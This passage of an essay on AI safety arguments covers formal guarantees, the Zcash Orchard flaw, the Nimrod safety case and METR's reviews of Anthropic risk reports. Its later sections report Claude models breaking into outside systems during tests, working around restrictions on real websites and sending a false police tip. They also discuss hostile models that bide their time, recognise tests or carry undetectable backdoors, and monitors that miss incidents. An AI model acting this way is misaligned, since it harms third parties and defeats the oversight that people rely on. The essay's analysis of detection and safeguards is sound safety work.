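In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) make a much wider claim for limits enforced outside the model. Their adversary is an AI with "infinite intelligence" that is trying to cause a catastrophe, knows all the source code and always finds the best strategy. A rule-enforcement module sits between this AI and the machinery it controls, such as a car's brakes and steering, and replaces any command that breaks the rules. Digital signatures and security chips protect the module and the rules from tampering. They conclude that even this AI can't get an unacceptable command to the machinery, as long as it can't physically attack the hardware.

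The proof assumes that a hash function never gives two inputs the same output, which is impossible for any function that shortens its input. There are $2^{257}$ messages of 257 bits and only $2^{256}$ hashes of 256 bits, so some messages must share a hash. Cryptographers assume only that nobody can find such a pair with feasible effort. Wang and colleagues call the chance of a collision negligible, which is true of accidental collisions but not when an opponent with unlimited computing power searches for one.

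They also write that an infinitely intelligent AI could break cryptography only by trying every key, which would take far longer than the remaining life of the Earth. But the attack Claude found on HAWK, like the weaknesses announced in December 2026, came from better mathematics. A more intelligent opponent is more likely to refute the assumption that a mathematical problem is hard, so nobody can hold that assumption fixed while letting the opponent's intelligence grow without limit. Signatures are a sound way to stop software tampering by an opponent with limited resources.

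The assumption about the rules is a bigger problem. Let $\text{rectify}(c, r, s)$ be the command that the module passes on when the AI sends command $c$, the rules are $r$ and the car is in state $s$. Wang and colleagues assume that

$$\text{there is an } r \text{ such that, for all } c \text{ and } s,\quad \text{rectify}(c, r, s) \text{ is acceptable in state } s.$$

One possible $c$ is no command. If a car is approaching a bend at speed and the AI does nothing, the rules alone must make the car brake or steer. The assumption therefore requires rules that can keep a car safe without help from the AI. Given such rules, the proof shows only that the car will apply them. Wang and colleagues say they treat the adequacy of the rules as a premise because they regard it as a matter for governance rather than technology.

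The model in their experiment was also far from an infinitely intelligent enemy. GPT-4o-mini had to find a path across small grid maps. On the largest, seven squares by seven, it succeeded 10% of the time alone and every time when the module rejected illegal moves and let it try again. The experiment shows that the module can correct an error-prone model when the rules are simple and the map is complete.

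### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, addresses the problem of the rules. Its approach has three parts. A world model describes what the AI's outputs could cause, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier produces a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model.

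Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols and that nobody has an adequate formal model of the physical world. Engineers used formal methods to verify software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain bugs but did not guarantee that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

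He expects AI threats to be much harder to model. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety.

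Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that they promise a measurable limit on the risk, not a failure rate of zero. Another commenter points out that the DNA proposal was narrower than Dickson suggests, since a machine that can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body.

Nora Ammann gives the main reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be incomplete as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For instance, it might imply only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact value. In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}$ be all the ways the world might behave according to the model, and let $w$ be the way it actually behaves. If $w$ is in $\mathcal{M}$, then

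$$P_w(\text{harm}) \le \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} P_m(\text{harm}),$$

so a limit on the right-hand side also limits the real risk. Ammann would add a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to a simpler backup system when they disagree. She would also verify the AI's behaviour for only a short period at a time.

External limits work well for some properties. Suppose a delivery robot can't move faster than 2 metres per second, and a separate device stops it within half a second of crossing a line. The robot can't get more than a metre past the line, whatever its software does. This conclusion rests on a model of the world that leaves out nearly everything, but the model is sound.

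It is much harder to see how this could work for a property such as "the AI doesn't manipulate anyone". A critic in the comments on Ammann's post asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. A model that predicts people's reactions in detail will sometimes be wrong, and then $w$ is no longer in $\mathcal{M}$. If the model instead allows any reaction to any sentence, then every sentence might cause harm, and the verifier would have to reject them all. Ammann hopes that AI will make it possible to model more complex systems well, which would help with machinery sooner than with people.

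Another critic in the same discussion approves of monitoring but notes that it would be pointless if the guarantee were certain. With a monitor, the guarantee is only that the risk stays below the limit as long as the world behaves as the model assumes and someone notices in time when it doesn't. That may be enough for a robot, which can stop, but it is much less useful when the first sign of a mistake is that a pathogen has already escaped.

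### Who has to be right instead of the model

As the promised property becomes broader, the guarantee depends more on human judgement.

| Guarantee | What people still have to get right | Example of harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing: the label stays the same within distance $R$ | The arithmetic and the sampling | A larger change to the image |
| AgentCrypt: only authorised people can read protected data | The labels, the wrapper and the encryption | A false answer to an authorised person |
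| CaMeL: injected text can't cause a forbidden tool call | The policies and the interpreter | A misleading summary |
| Governable AI: every command obeys the rules | The rules, the sensors and the hardware | A crash that the rules failed to foresee |
| Guaranteed safe AI: the risk of harm stays below a limit | The world model and the specification | Anything the model or specification omits |

Except for smoothing, these systems move decisions from the model to whoever writes the policies, labels, rules or specification. This is usually an improvement, because people can read and debate a policy, and it won't behave differently when someone tests it. But defining harm is still difficult, and Villa and colleagues left it to an unspecified test in their security games. These guarantees provide no evidence that the policies or rules are good, so a developer who cites one should also present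 that evidence.

When a harm is simple enough to define completely, a narrow guarantee may be enough. If a bank refuses to pay out more than $1,000 a day from an account that an AI agent controls, the agent can't lose more than $30,000 of the account's money in a 30-day month, whether the agent is hostile, faulty or deceived. The limit doesn't protect the account's owner if they move a million dollars themselves on the agent's investment advice.

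## How a failed argument can go unnoticed and what would expose it

If an AI agent drained $30,000 from that bank account, the owner would see it on the next statement. Many safety arguments concern harms that leave no such record, so an argument can fail while people keep relying on it.

The formula for judging a red team's clean report also applies to months of use without trouble. In this case, $q$ is the probability someone initially assigns to a dangerous flaw, and $d$ is the chance that such a flaw would have produced a visible sign by now. If $q$ is 20% and $d$ is 90%, a year without trouble lowers the probability of a flaw to about 2%. If $d$ is zero, the probability stays at 20% however long the system runs without trouble.

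Rare harms make $d$ small. Suppose a developer claims that its system will have one serious accident every 10,000 years, but the true rate is one every 100 years. Ten years without an accident would be 99.9% likely at the claimed rate and 90% likely at the true rate. After those ten years, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the true rate a 48% chance.

Accidents happen at random, but an adversary can choose when to act. A hostile model that expects more access after a year of good work benefits from working well for that year, and its record will look just like an honest model's. When it acts, a successful attack may look like normal operation. For example, a forged signature passes the same check as a genuine one, and a research paper with a subtly false result reads like any other.

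Trust in the argument reduces $d$ further if, as Koblitz and Menezes fear, people stop looking for flaws in whatever counts as proven.

### Coins that nobody could count

Zcash is a digital currency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Its Orchard pool of private coins opened in May 2022. Anyone who spends coins there attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the payment follows the rules, such as the rule against creating new money. Programmers write the rules as a list of equations, called a circuit. The network accepts a payment if the proof shows that the payment's secret numbers satisfy every equation.

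The list of equations was incomplete, so a spender could put false inputs into one of the circuit's multiplications and still pass the check, as Wilcox, McGee and Hornby explain in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*. A much simpler circuit can have the same kind of gap. Suppose a rule requires that tripling the secret number $x$ recorded in a coin gives the published number 12. The circuit needs two equations, $3u = 12$ and $u = x$. If a programmer leaves out the second, someone whose coin records 5 can use $u = 4$, and the proof passes. The proof is valid because 4 satisfies the only equation in the list.

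Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, found the real flaw on 29 May 2026 after using Claude Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic had released the day before, to examine the Orchard circuit. Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, had hired him in April to look for such problems. He also used the model to write a complete attack, which created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Zcash's developers finished an emergency repair on 2 June.

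The flaw had been exploitable for four years. In a currency with public amounts, anyone can add up the coins and notice extra ones. Orchard hides the amounts, and its counterfeits look exactly like real coins, so Wilcox and colleagues say that cryptography alone can't determine whether anyone used the flaw before the repair. $d$ was close to zero for a counterfeiter who didn't create too many coins.

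Wilcox and colleagues think an earlier attack is unlikely. They point out that the flaw had escaped years of scrutiny by some of the world's best cryptographers, and that Hornby was using the latest AI tools to search for flaws before any attacker found them. They add that the quick repair left little time for an attack after the discovery.

These reasons are weaker than they look. The years of scrutiny suggest that the flaw was hard to find, but people had relied on the same record to conclude that there was no flaw. The record also includes only people who would have reported what they found, and a counterfeiter would have kept quiet. The quick repair closed a gap of a few days, but it doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw in the previous four years. To their credit, Wilcox and colleagues tell users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's.

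They propose that the network open a new pool and rely on a count instead of trust, using a "turnstile" at the exit from Orchard to add up all the coins that leave. Suppose a million coins went in. If the network lets at most a million out, counterfeits can't inflate the currency as a whole, and an attempt to take out more would reveal them. But the count doesn't show which coins are fake. A reader who replied to the announcement pointed out that a counterfeiter could withdraw coins first, and honest owners would then be unable to withdraw theirs. Lost coins could also hide counterfeiting. If people have lost the keys to 50,000 coins, a counterfeiter could take out 50,000 fakes without the total exceeding a million.

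Shielded Labs also started a project to formally verify the circuit, and two consultants from zkSecurity began a one-week audit of the code on 8 June for another Zcash organisation. Both may find other flaws, but neither can show whether anyone exploited this one.

### A safety case that nobody read closely

Skilled people looked for the flaw in Zcash and missed it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, failed even though the relevant hazard was recorded in its own files. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably escaped and touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The danger came from the original design and later modifications, and had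 existed for decades.

BAE Systems, a defence company, drew up most of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a team at the Ministry of Defence. The aircraft had already flown for more than thirty years, so the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not tell the ministry's team how many there were. The team later classed the fire hazard from the hot duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without properly checking it.

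Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He also thought people had missed a warning in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. That aircraft landed safely, and nobody re-examined the safety case's conclusions about the ducts.

This is the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues fear for AI. An outsider can't tell from a thick document and an independent adviser's approval whether anyone has thought hard about the hazards. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would set out to find dangers instead of confirming that there are none.

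### What METR thought of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is in some ways the opposite of the Nimrod document. It covers the company's models up to July 2026. Anthropic makes eight claims about the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims or habits its developer didn't intend, causes catastrophic harm. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe misalignment of a kind nobody has noticed is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Anthropic also claims explicitly that its list of threats is sufficient, an assumption that many safety cases leave unstated. It then lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models might have more hidden ability or recognise tests more often than it believes.

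According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, and it led Anthropic to judge that the past risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was higher than it had thought.

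Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself. These include AI agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make it less reassuring when a monitor reads that reasoning and finds nothing wrong.

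In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

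How much a clean result should reassure a reader depends on how likely the checks are to catch a dangerously misaligned model. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and Anthropic's checks find nothing. If the checks would catch such a model 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 1%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, the probability falls to about 7%, and the reader then depends on the model being too weak to do much damage.

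METR's conclusion is an inability argument, and the review appeared about three months after the period it covers. If METR's trend held, the best public models could by then handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as they could at the end of that period.

METR had identified the same weakness in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, since models may notice when they are being tested.

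A model can also cross a warning threshold without anyone noticing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly measure further progress, so a warning that depends on such tests may never be triggered.

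### Incidents that took months to surface

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Anthropic had found the incidents by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, and staff found these only in August while collecting material for METR.

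Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the designers of the actual search already knew what the four looked like.

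Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who complains that the company had also written to Congress blaming the configuration mistake instead of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A developer has a motive to attribute an incident to a technical slip, because it can then fix the slip and leave its safety argument unchanged.

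The next disclosure, on 9 October, concerned less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so nobody had much reason to ask who had sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

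Anthropic found no sign that the models in the four break-ins had tried to conceal anything, yet one of the incidents went unnoticed for seven months. A developer should expect to take longer to discover the actions of a model that does try to hide them. Examining the model itself may not help, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible inspection can find certain hidden behaviours.

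### Making failures visible

A developer can learn how long a failure would go unnoticed by staging harmless failures. Staff could send requests that a classifier ought to block, without telling the people who watch for alarms, and record whether anyone responds and how soon. One request a day would reveal a complete breakdown within a day instead of eleven months. A partial gap would take longer to find. If the classifier misses 5% of traffic, each random test has a 5% chance of exposing the gap, so staff would need 59 daily tests, or about two months, for a 95% chance of finding it.

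Real incidents are good tests for monitors. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the break-ins, the newest ones, which can block an action as it happens, caught them reliably. Another kind, which examines transcripts afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident, and nobody would have known this from its record in everyday use. But staged failures have the same limits as weaknesses planted for a red team, and a model that recognises a staged failure can behave well until it is over.

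Outside reviewers can catch some of what the developer overlooks or prefers not to see, if they have the evidence. METR's October reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reviewers can also get a report changed, as when Anthropic revised two of its reports during METR's reviews in early 2026. METR published its opinion of both the original and the revised text.

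METR's access is improving. For the October review, which METR called "relatively lightweight", the reviewers had only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that since 15 October six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company has no veto over their published risk analysis.

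The public still sees less than the reviewers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, so readers know where they have to trust METR. That is much better than an undisclosed omission, but readers can't check the missing evidence. An independent reviewer also helps only if it actually does the review, as QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case shows.

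### When an argument should lapse

A developer can state in advance what would void its argument. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from two of its models was very low, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treats that scope as part of the argument. A model outside that scope needs a new assessment, even if nothing has gone wrong.

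Such a condition works only if someone measures it. The cybersecurity tests depended on the models having no internet connection. A short program could have checked this before each test by trying to reach an outside address, and cancelled the test if it connected. The condition "the model has not become much better at research" is hard to measure, and METR and Anthropic could reasonably disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

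A safety argument with an expiry date lapses even if none of the listed triggers occurs, so the date covers changes that nobody thought to list. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. At the current rate, time horizons more than triple in six months, so an argument that relies on limited capabilities should expire after three. Expiry also needs a consequence, because if the developer may keep using the model anyway, the date is only a reminder.

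Better tools for attackers can be another reason to reopen an argument. Hornby found the Zcash flaw one day after a more capable model came out. A developer could have someone re-examine its most important safeguards whenever such a model appears.

### Reporting duties and spare safeguards

Three American states require some of these measures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on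 Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

Incident reports help other developers, who may have made the same mistake, and give regulators a record to compare with the safety frameworks. But reporting deadlines only start once a developer knows about an incident. The January break-in went undetected for seven months, and a 72-hour limit would not have shortened that. A false tip in a spam folder probably wouldn't count as a critical safety incident at all. Audits and whistleblower protection are more likely to uncover what a company doesn't know or doesn't want to report. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to use staged failures, expiry dates and spare safeguards.

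Unlike the other remedies, extra safeguards that the argument doesn't need can prevent harm even if nobody discovers that the argument has failed. In the cybersecurity tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, as is usual for such tests, so isolation from the internet was the only barrier. Anthropic later found that one released model's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it initially disclosed. Leaving the classifiers on would have spoiled a test of what the models can do, but the testers could have added a second network barrier without affecting the results.

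A safeguard that seems to do nothing is hard to keep. It costs money and slows the system down, and an engineer who reads the safety case will see that the argument works without it. Krawczyk saw the same about a check in his key agreement protocol and dropped it.

A spare safeguard can also hide the failure of the main one. Suppose the main safeguard stops working and the spare blocks 99% of what gets through. The developer sees almost no harm and may conclude that the main safeguard works, although only the spare is now preventing harm. To catch this, the developer should record every time the spare blocks something and investigate each case as a failure of the main safeguard.
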